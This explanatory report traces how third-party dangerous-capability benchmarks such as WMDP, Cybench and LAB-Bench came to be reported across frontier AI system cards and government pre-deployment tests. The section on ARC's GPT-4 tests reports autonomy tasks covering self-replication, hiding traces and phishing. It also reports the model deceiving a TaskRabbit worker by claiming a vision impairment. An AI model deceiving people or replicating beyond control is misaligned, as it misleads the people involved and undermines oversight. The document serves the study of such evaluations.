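# How outside benchmarks came to be shared across frontier AI system cards

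## What system cards report, and when a test counts as shared

A system card is the safety document that an AI developer publishes when it releases a new model. It describes what the model can do, which harms the developer tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards the developer added. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card", while Google prefers "model card", according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on the format. Researchers who study these documents often call them "model reports". The contents are similar enough that "system card" can refer to all three.

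A system card covers many topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September of that year, starts with weapons and hacking, then covers child safety, election integrity, political even-handedness and the model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input. The results that bear on catastrophic harm are in the dangerous capability section. A dangerous capability test measures whether a model could help cause severe harm, not whether customers would find it useful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The usual areas are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test for deception.

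Developers write many of these tests themselves, so a reader comparing the dangers of two companies' models tends to find that their system cards report mostly different tests. A few tests by outside groups appear in several companies' cards, and those might allow a comparison.

### How the results feed into decisions

Developers act on the results through a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards are required at which capability levels, called thresholds. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. In that card, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.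 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released the general-use version with extra biological safeguards.

OpenAI uses levels named High and Critical. In its GPT-5.6 card, it put all three versions of the model at High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was at Critical for cybersecurity and was the first model OpenAI had released externally at High for self-improvement, according to a company passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

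The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to use tests to reach a decision. Comparing the new model with an earlier one takes the least work. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already considers safe to release, it may need no deeper testing. Otherwise the developer can test for bottlenecks, the specific skills that experts believe stand between an attacker and serious harm. The developer often compares the model's score on these tests with a human baseline, the score that people, usually experts, get on the same test. A simulation takes the most work. In it, novices work through a harmless stand-in for an attack, some with the model's help and some without.

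Benchmarks are mostly useful as low-effort checks for ruling out danger. A low score on a relevant test is reassuring, while a high score mostly means the developer should investigate further. Once the top models all score near the maximum, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes them.

Developers use judgement to get from a score to a verdict, and they do not always explain how. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2 but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher score would have reached it. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Two developers could therefore report the same score on the same test and reach different verdicts.

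### Who writes the tests, and who can run them

Whether a test can ever appear in a second company's card depends on who wrote it and who has access to it. Five kinds turn up:

- An in-house suite is one that the developer writes and holds itself. An example is Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery, which, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), covers 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities that a model has to find again.
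- A commissioned test comes from an outside contractor, who writes it for one developer and usually does not release it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, list one in the card for Claude Opus 4: 33 private questions on biological weapons, from the consultancy Deloitte.
- An openly released benchmark is available to anyone. WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, belongs here.
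- A restricted-access benchmark goes only to approved users. The Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", in the words of the Claude Opus 4.5 card that TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes.
- An evaluator-run test stays with one outside body, which runs it on several developers' models. The company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* works this way, with 78 model reports by mid-November 2026, though the benchmarks it displays most prominently concern safeguards and agents' behaviour more than raw capability.

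A third-party benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, made by a group other than the developer under test. Some are released openly, and others have restricted access. Published questions about weapons can inform an attacker, and anything on the open web may end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination and can inflate the model's score. Keeping the questions private avoids much of this risk, but fewer people can then check the test.

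These categories overlap. SecureBio lets developers use its virology test and also runs tests itself. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests it ran on OpenAI's model before release, with the company's biological content filters switched off. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), records that OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, to an open-ended format to make it harder and more realistic. The ProtocolQA score OpenAI published therefore came from a test that was partly an outsider's and partly its own.

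SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body, often a government institute, tests a model before release. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and Frontier Design as outside testers of Mythos 5.2. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Comparisons should be cleanest when one tester uses one method on many companies' models, but if those limits vary from company to company, the results may reflect the limits as much as the model.

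### Three degrees of sharing

A shared benchmark is a third-party benchmark that at least two developers report in their system cards. This definition is loose because "the same test" can mean several things. Two cards share a test in name when both developers report a score under the same title, even if the tests differ. They share it in content when the questions and answer format also match. They share it in full when the number of attempts and the harness (the software, tools and prompts through which a model takes the test) match too. Scores can be compared directly only when the test is shared in full.

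The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a reported score, even when the tasks, format and tools are identical. Suppose developers A and B both use the same 40 capture-the-flag tasks, staged hacking exercises that a solver completes by finding a hidden string. A's model has a 20% chance of solving any given task on one attempt, B's model has a 30% chance, and attempts are independent. A allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any succeeds. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, so A can expect to report 89%, or 36 tasks. B allows one attempt and can expect to report 30%, or 12 tasks.

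B's model is better at hacking under either rule. With ten attempts it would have solved about 97% of the tasks, and with one attempt A's model would have solved 20%. A reader comparing the two cards would wrongly conclude that A's model is about three times as good.

Reed and colleagues compared three 2025 cards, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found versions of the Virology Capabilities Test in all three, but the question sets and answer formats differed. None of the cards fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's best performance, so readers could not tell whether any test was shared in full. Refusals also make scores harder to compare, because a model that declines to answer earns no marks even if it knows the answer. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. For a fair comparison,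 developers also have to test with safeguards in the same state or correct for refusals in the same way.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risk. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 cases, a small part of the collection, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores diverged by more than 5%. Since the model was nominally the same each time, the likely explanations are differences in set-up and chance. Chance may account for a fair share, because the paper used one flat cut-off that ignores sampling variation. Readers can seldom tell which explanation applies, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.

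### How common sharing is among benchmarks in general

The nearest thing to a base rate for judging whether a handful of shared safety tests is many or few comes from Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They chose 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, based on their standing in a public model ranking and their inclusion in Stanford's AI Index. They manually reviewed the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 and recorded every benchmark the developers highlighted.

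The announcements included 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. None of the 231 addressed safety.

Baack and colleagues looked at press releases and company blogs and left out model cards, where they say developers usually put safety results. The 63.2% is therefore a base rate for benchmarks in general, and it may transfer poorly to system cards, because a high score in an announcement helps sell the model, while a high score on a dangerous capability test can oblige the company to add safeguards. The figure also has biases in opposite directions. More than a quarter of the benchmarks had come out only in 2025, so rivals had little time to pick them up. But the researchers counted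 variants of a benchmark as one unless the logic of the test was fundamentally different, so developers counted as sharing a benchmark may have run different versions of it, and full sharing must be rarer.

Developers also have fewer safety tests to choose from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement, in its safety framework, that public benchmarks make models easier to compare but that "not many are directly targeted to measure frontier risks". Two companies could therefore pick the same safety test more easily than the same mathematics or coding benchmark, since there are hundreds of those.

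A test's quality does not seem to determine whether it spreads. Baack and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in developers' announcements came after that report.

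An outside test might come to appear in several companies' system cards in four ways. The simplest is public availability, since a developer can download an open benchmark and run it without asking anyone. Outside groups that test models or advise on testing can also recommend the same tests to one company after another. Once one card reports a test, rivals may report it too because readers know it and look for the number. Finally, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute choose tests to run before a release, which gives developers a reason to run the same ones themselves.

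## 2023 to mid-2024: developers write their own tests

In early 2023 developers had almost no ready-made tests of whether a model was dangerous, and OpenAI relied mostly on human testers. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside specialists to probe the model, a practice called red teaming, and summarised their findings in the system card inside its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Red teamers who looked at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. The model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was bad at building exploits for them. OpenAI published these conclusions without a question set or scoring rule, so other developers could not have repeated the exercise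 on their own models.

### ARC's tests of GPT-4

The best-known test in that card came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4 to assess whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC designed and ran the tests.

ARC turned GPT-4 into an agent by wrapping it in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this agent, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account for a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit,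 an online marketplace for odd jobs. The model asked one TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

In preliminary tests, ARC found an earlier version of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and the version OpenAI released had a longer context length and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

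In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and no one formally expected the findings to affect release decisions.

By the spring of 2023, ARC had worked with the models of two rival companies. On 17 March it posted more information on both in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (METR, 2023). Its first full public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), followed later that year and named the cluster of skills "autonomous replication and adaptation". A post introducing the report, *ARC Evals new report*, described it as a pilot study. The team concluded that casual users without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely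 to get the tested versions of GPT-4 or Claude anywhere near the threshold. It also found that prompting and software had a large effect on what an agent could do, and that fine-tuning by the labs for unrelated purposes could raise these abilities too. Even a single evaluator running the same tasks on two companies' models would therefore have had to consider how well it had set up each model.

### Each company sets its own thresholds

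Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Both linked test results to safeguards. Anthropic assigned a safety level to the model as a whole. A model would need the third level of safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of autonomy. Because the misuse threshold depended on that comparison, a score on a set of weapons questions alone would not have shown whether a model had crossed it. OpenAI graded cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy separately, from Low to Critical, so it needed a persuasion test, which Anthropic's policy did not require.

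Google was already testing its models before it published its first framework in May 2024. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes tests in four areas. Google gave the models a command line and a range of capture-the-flag tasks. The most capable versions solved various entry-level tasks, but all of the models struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. To test persuasion and deception, Google had models talk one-to-one with human participants. It also tested whether agents could acquire resources and improve themselves, which it called self-proliferation, and found that they were not close to succeeding on most of these tasks. Finally, it tested situational awareness, meaning whether a model could reason about its surrounding infrastructure and modify it when it had an incentive to. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities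 to do so.

Google's report cites Kinniment and colleagues on self-proliferation, so ARC's ideas had reached a third developer within the year. The citation doesn't show that Google ran ARC's tasks.

Google DeepMind's researchers described a fuller programme in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. It covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (close to what the Gemini report had called situational awareness). The company's own staff wrote most of the tests and ran them on the Gemini 1.0 models. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. The company later released some of the tasks, which made it more open than its competitors. The hacking tests also included outsiders' tasks, such as InterCode-CTF.

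### Why the tests stayed in-house

The developers gave few reasons for writing their own tests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave a clearer account from outside the labs in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describing the tests as "private, manual, and highly-specific". They complained that each test covered only a few ways of causing harm, so a model could do badly on all of them and still be dangerous in some other way. They also thought secrecy held back research on reducing the risk.

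Many of the 2023 tests would have been hard to share even if every company had wanted to, because they depended on manual work. To run a phishing attempt against a chosen person or a study with human participants, someone has to recruit people, supervise the agent and judge the outcome.

Publishing tests about weapons was also dangerous. Li and colleagues wrote that building a dataset of sensitive information directly "would increase the attack capabilities of malicious actors". When OpenAI printed an example from its weapons testing in the GPT-4 card, it added that the information was "available online and insufficiently specific for recreating a dual-use substance". This danger explains the secrecy about biology and chemistry tests well, but it explains much less of the secrecy about hacking exercises, which universities and competitions publish all the time.

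Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, gave developers another reason to keep their questions private. OpenAI checked how many questions from the school and professional exams in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* were in the model's training data. Outsiders can't make this check because they don't have the data.

The simplest explanation is that there was little else to use. OpenAI's next reports support this, since the company used outside tasks once they were available. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) still led with OpenAI's own autonomy tasks, such as loading an open-source language model onto a rented cloud server. GPT-4o scored 0% across 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. But OpenAI also added selected machine learning engineering tasks from METR, where the model failed all ten trials, and SWE-Bench, a public benchmark of software problems,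 where it scored 19%. METR had meanwhile released a task suite, software tools and measurement guidelines for anyone to use, which its founder, Barnes, introduced as a "beta".

The number of attempts allowed differed even within this card. GPT-4o scored 95% on OpenAI's research coding interview, where a question counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded, and 19% on SWE-Bench, where it had one attempt.

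### InterCode-CTF

The first outside hacking benchmark that developers could easily adopt was InterCode-CTF, which a university group, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, presented in *Language Agents as Hackers* at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. Its 100 capture-the-flag tasks all come from picoCTF, a computer security competition for high school students.

In each task, the model gets a written instruction and the files it needs, such as a program, an image or a text file, with the flag hidden somewhere in them. Each turn, the model sends a Bash or Python command, and the software runs it in an isolated environment and returns the output or an error message. The model scores 1 if it submits the right flag and 0 if it runs out of turns, which Yang and colleagues limited to ten. Scoring is fully automatic, which is a large part of why the set was easy for others to adopt.

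Two of the researchers built the set in six hours. They solved each problem on the picoCTF website, rebuilt it in their own environment, and solved it again there to make sure it could be solved. The work involved is very unlikely to be why companies didn't share hacking tests in 2023.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It did best on general skills, solving 20 of 33, but solved only 4 of 19 in cryptography and none of the four in binary exploitation (attacking a compiled program). When its first approach failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. Yang and colleagues concluded that models had basic security knowledge but couldn't carry out multi-step tasks without further help.

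A low score on problems meant for teenagers is fairly good evidence that a model is not a capable hacker in that set-up. A high score is weak evidence that it could attack defended systems, since the set has many general-skills tasks and only two web tasks. The competition was also popular and public, so solutions could easily end up in training data.

### How WMDP was built

Li and colleagues released the paper on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, on 5 March 2024. They came from more than 20 institutions, including the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and SecureBio. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to build, or about $55 a question.

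Academics and technical consultants needed to measure hazardous knowledge in public without publishing any. They began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through, and then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. For hacking, the stages ran from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in.

They sorted that knowledge by hazard. General textbook facts were harmless, and a model ought to keep them. Instructions for causing mass harm were too dangerous to publish. The questions covered knowledge between these extremes and were of three kinds. Precursor questions cover work that comes before the dangerous step, because a model that lacks that earlier knowledge probably can't manage the step itself. Neighbour questions cover material close to the sensitive information on the same topic. Component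 questions cover one part of something that is dangerous only as a whole, such as one piece of a cyberweapon.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Filtering for release was a separate job:

- Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team dropped it at once.
- For biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay, two further experts judged whether each question was sensitive.
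- Outside lawyers helped the team assess the set against US export controls.

The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and it used them to check whether the public ones worked as a proxy. It tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both sets, before and after trying to remove hazardous knowledge from it. Both times, the model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small model. The proxy might not hold for a much stronger model, which might know the public material thoroughly and the private material less well.

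### What a WMDP score means

Li and colleagues wrote that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model that scores well is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may not be able to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. To the objection that materials and equipment, rather than knowledge, limit attackers, they replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken those barriers, and that some knowledge helps people get round them.

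Like other benchmarks, WMDP was mostly useful for ruling out danger, and GPT-4's biology score was already too high for that. GPT-4 scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25%.

WMDP was also meant to test "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a trained model. The paper introduced a method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text while trying to leave its processing of ordinary text alone. On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point, to 57.1%. Scores in neighbouring subjects fell more. On ordinary virology questions, for example, the score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. When the team applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then trained it further on the hacking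 material, its cybersecurity score recovered.

Unlearning researchers have kept using WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), for example, uses it to measure how much a model has forgotten. These researchers want to lower a model's WMDP score without lowering its other scores, whereas a developer testing for danger wants to know how high the score can go. WMDP's popularity in research papers is therefore weak evidence that developers trusted it as a safety test.

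### First uses by developers

Google DeepMind was probably the first frontier developer to report results on InterCode-CTF, in its March 2024 paper, about three months after the workshop. The Gemini report of December 2023 mentions "a range of different capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges" without naming them, so Google may have used the set earlier.

The version of *InterCode* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's open collection of ready-to-run tests, has 78 of the original 100 tasks, leaving out 22 that need internet access. Its task name starts with "gdm", Google DeepMind's usual initials. By default, it allows three wrong submissions and 50 messages, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed ten turns. Its scores therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's original score of 40, although both versions are called InterCode.

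It is less clear which developer first reported WMDP in a safety document. Several companies had it in their system cards by 2025, but its question set also changed. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page, which is 489 more than the later version. Comparing a score from the spring of 2024 with a later one therefore requires knowing which version the developer used.

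## Mid-2024 to early 2025: public benchmarks and the first government tests

In the second half of 2024, three outside groups released tests that were closer to practical work than WMDP's questions or InterCode-CTF's school-level puzzles. The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench for biology, a Stanford University team released Cybench for hacking, and METR released RE-Bench for AI research. In the same months, the US and UK governments tested two frontier models before release, and the US government used LAB-Bench and Cybench in its tests.

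### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse wants to automate scientific research and built LAB-Bench to measure progress towards that goal. Rodriques (2024) announced it on 16 July in *LAB-Bench*. He wrote that most science benchmarks tested knowledge, whereas FutureHouse wanted to know whether a model could do research tasks. The 2,457 multiple-choice questions fall into eight categories. Between them, the first seven cover finding information in papers, supplementary files and databases, reading figures and tables, working with DNA and protein sequences, and reasoning about laboratory protocols. The eighth, Cloning Scenarios, has 41 questions about multi-step plans for assembling pieces of DNA. Rodriques expected each question in this category to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

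Rodriques treated a good LAB-Bench score as a sign that a model might be a useful colleague, and did not present the benchmark as a safety test. A safety tester can treat the same score as a warning, because someone working with a dangerous pathogen also has to handle sequences and fix failed protocols. But the score measures general laboratory competence and is only indirect evidence about weapons.

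FutureHouse also had people answer the questions to set a human baseline. They could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Nearly every model did far worse than the people, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them on one measure in the table-reading category. In the categories that need databases or sequence software, part of the gap came from the models' lack of tools, and Rodriques expected them to improve a lot once they had them. The human evaluators often skipped the Cloning Scenarios because they were so laborious, so the baseline there may understate how well a trained biologist would do with effort.

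FutureHouse chose multiple choice because it did not trust models to grade open answers reliably. This format let a model score above chance by ruling out unlikely options. Rodriques recommended checking multiple-choice results by having people grade open answers, and OpenAI's later open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the protocol category, was a partial step toward this.

FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept 20% private to watch for contamination. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training. Only FutureHouse can run this check, so a developer testing its own model has to rely on the 1,967 public questions.

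Running that part takes little work. A developer needs the question files, which anyone can download, and a model that can read images for the figure and table questions. The UK government's version, Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, requires two Python packages and one command for each category. It reports three measures, because models may answer "insufficient information". Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 30%, its precision (the share of attempted questions it got right) is 75% and its coverage is 40%. Two developers could run the same questions and publish very different numbers if they chose different measures.

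### Cybench

The Stanford team released *Cybench* in August 2024 to provide an open test with harder tasks than those then available (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). InterCode-CTF took its tasks from a high school competition, and another public set took them from a university one. OpenAI and the UK institute had graded hacking tasks by level, up to professional, but had not released them, so nobody else could easily run them.

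Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It uses recent competitions to reduce contamination, and nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category.

In each task, the agent gets a short description and some starter files. It works in a container, which is an isolated software environment, running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. Tasks that involve attacking a server run that server in a separate container. The agent sends commands and earns its score much as in InterCode-CTF. Because many published hacking challenges no longer work, the team wrote a solution script for every task and set up automatic checks that the tasks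 could still be built and solved.

Cybench also splits tasks into subtasks so that a model can earn partial credit. A task that ends with retrieving a secret, called the flag, might have earlier steps for finding leaked credentials, finding the insecure code and writing the exploit. The benchmark reports three scores. Unguided performance is the share of tasks a model solves without subtasks, subtask-guided performance is the share in which it finds the flag after working through the earlier steps, and subtask performance is the average share of steps it gets right. A different model led on each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of tasks unguided, GPT-4o solved 17.5% with guidance, and OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 46.8% on subtasks. A reader who sees "Cybench score" in a system card needs to know which of the three the developer means.

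The human baseline is the first solve time, which is how long the first team to solve the task took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They rank the tasks by difficulty using real results but don't show how many tasks a typical professional would solve. In Stanford's unguided runs, no model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

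The team supplied its own agent, which had 15 steps per task and remembered only its last three responses and their results. The team also tried three variations of the agent. In one, which let the agent work through a simulated terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best result in three attempts rose from 17.5% to 20.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10.0%. Running different companies' models in the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

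Zhang and colleagues released all the code and data, after considering whether it might help attackers. They compared the agent to penetration-testing tools, which are already public and which security staff use to attack their own systems. They also argued that similar work was available, that governments needed evidence, and that other scientists should be able to reproduce the results. They added that current agents couldn't complete difficult tasks, though they accepted that releasing the benchmark might speed up the development of stronger ones. This last argument gets weaker as models improve. The benchmark's protection against contamination also weakens over time, because each new model trains on more recent data.

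Developers could run Cybench without permission, but they had to set up the containers and connect a model to an agent, which takes more engineering than running a set of questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded both Cybench and FutureHouse's evaluation work.

### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on AI research and development. *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with a METR staff member on The Cognitive Revolution, describes seven tasks of three types: making code run faster, reducing a model's error, and raising a model's win rate. An agent may have to optimise code for graphics processors, repair a corrupted model or train a language model to answer questions. One task is to turn GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, into an effective chatbot.

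Most of these tasks have no single right answer. Code can always run a little faster, for example, whereas a hacking agent either finds the flag or doesn't. Readers therefore need a comparison with human experts to know whether an improvement is impressive. METR designed the tasks so that most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, a forum commentary on METR's later research.

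METR's *RE-Bench* repository describes the tasks as example material for measuring autonomous research ability. They follow the METR Task Standard, a common format intended to make tasks easier to share, and METR provides a setup guide for running them in its own software, Vivaria. A developer using a different system would have to make the tasks and that system compatible. Each attempt also requires graphics processors and a lot of computing time, which makes RE-Bench the most demanding of the three to run. The frontier AI companies that publish system cards have plenty of both, so these requirements were probably a bigger obstacle for universities.

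### The institutes test Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), as it was then called, tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named both institutes and METR as outside testers. On 19 November, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their methods and results in *Joint Pre-Deployment Test*.

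The test was joint in the sense that the institutes compared methods and findings. Each ran its own set of tests:

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench: five of eight categories in the main test | Findings not published |
| Hacking | Cybench: all 40 tasks | 47 tasks: 15 public, 32 private |
| Software and AI research | MLAgentBench: 9 of 13 tasks | 14 families of tasks, just over half adapted from METR |
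| Safeguards | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | Part of HarmBench, a private set of harmful requests, and AgentHarm, which UK AISI helped write |

US AISI explained its choice of LAB-Bench in the most detail. Models were already at or near expert level on many tests of textbook biology, so another small gain on those tests would reveal little about risk. LAB-Bench tested practical work and came with a baseline from PhD-level experts. The five categories held 1,166 questions, and US AISI considered protocols, sequences and cloning especially relevant to biological risk. It also ran all eight categories in FutureHouse's original set-up, without tools.

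For the main test, US AISI changed the setup to give the models a Python environment with biology packages, because the human experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions. It also required the models to answer every question. The experts had been allowed to skip questions, so US AISI gave them the score expected from guessing on each one they skipped.

With tools, Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and worse on figures, protocols and cloning. Without tools, it did worse than the experts on sequences too. Whether the model appeared to have passed human experts in this area therefore depended on its tools. US AISI also noted that it had tested practical research skills, not weapons knowledge, and that laboratory studies with people would provide more information about real-world effects.

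UK AISI tested Claude on 15 public and 32 private hacking tasks and explained why it used both. The public tasks came from a university competition, and the competitors' results helped UK AISI's reviewers judge the tasks' difficulty. Specialists inside and outside the institute wrote the private tasks to represent specific kinds of misuse, and private tasks are also less likely to be in training data. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks. UK AISI said this could be consistent with contamination, but the two sets of tasks were small and differed in other ways.

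The reviewers rated each task by the experience a person would need. Claude solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the lowest level, meant for people with technical skills but no security background, and 36% of the 14 tasks for people with one to three years in the field. UK AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. To find out how much human help Claude needed, its staff then gave hints and corrections on three tasks, but Claude still couldn't finish them.

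To test AI research ability, US AISI used MLAgentBench, a public set of tasks in which an agent tries to improve a machine learning model. It left out four tasks that had little or no starting code. Claude averaged 57% on a scale where 0% is the unimproved model and 100% is the best human result. UK AISI's tasks took a human expert between a few minutes and several hours, and included some that METR had published. RE-Bench came out too late to be used in this round.

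### Cybench under two set-ups

The institutes also tested three older models for comparison, all of which Stanford had already run on Cybench. In Stanford's single attempt, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 17.5% of the tasks and o1-preview had solved 10.0%. When US AISI ran the same 40 tasks ten times each, the two models had nearly the same average success rate per attempt, 25.3% for Claude and 25.8% for o1-preview.

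o1-preview solved eight tasks in all ten of US AISI's attempts, compared with four tasks at Stanford, a improvement that luck can't explain. US AISI allowed 100 messages instead of Stanford's 15 steps, gave the agent a record of everything it had done so far, added tools and fixed bugs in some tasks. It found that cutting the limit to 15 steps lowered every model's score significantly, while cutting it from 100 to 50 lowered the upgraded Claude's success rate by less than 1%. With the longer limit, models also solved a task that had taken the first human team 75 minutes, well past the 11-minute maximum Stanford had reported.

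Each institute's own comparison between models is cleaner, since every model had the same number of attempts and messages, but the institutes warned against treating it as a reliable ranking. They had optimised their agents for the two Claude models, partly to avoid underestimating the one about to be released. This makes sense for a safety test, where missing a danger is worse than exaggerating one, but it may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage.

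### The institutes test o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, after the same two institutes had tested it. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned their tests but left out the results, which came out later that month in a separate government document. Those results were the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison with Anthropic's model.

That second *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered biology, hacking, and software and AI research, but not safeguards. US AISI again used LAB-Bench, Cybench and MLAgentBench, and added a free-response version of the biology questions. UK AISI used 47 hacking tasks, with the same split between public and private. Neither institute used RE-Bench, although METR had released it the month before.

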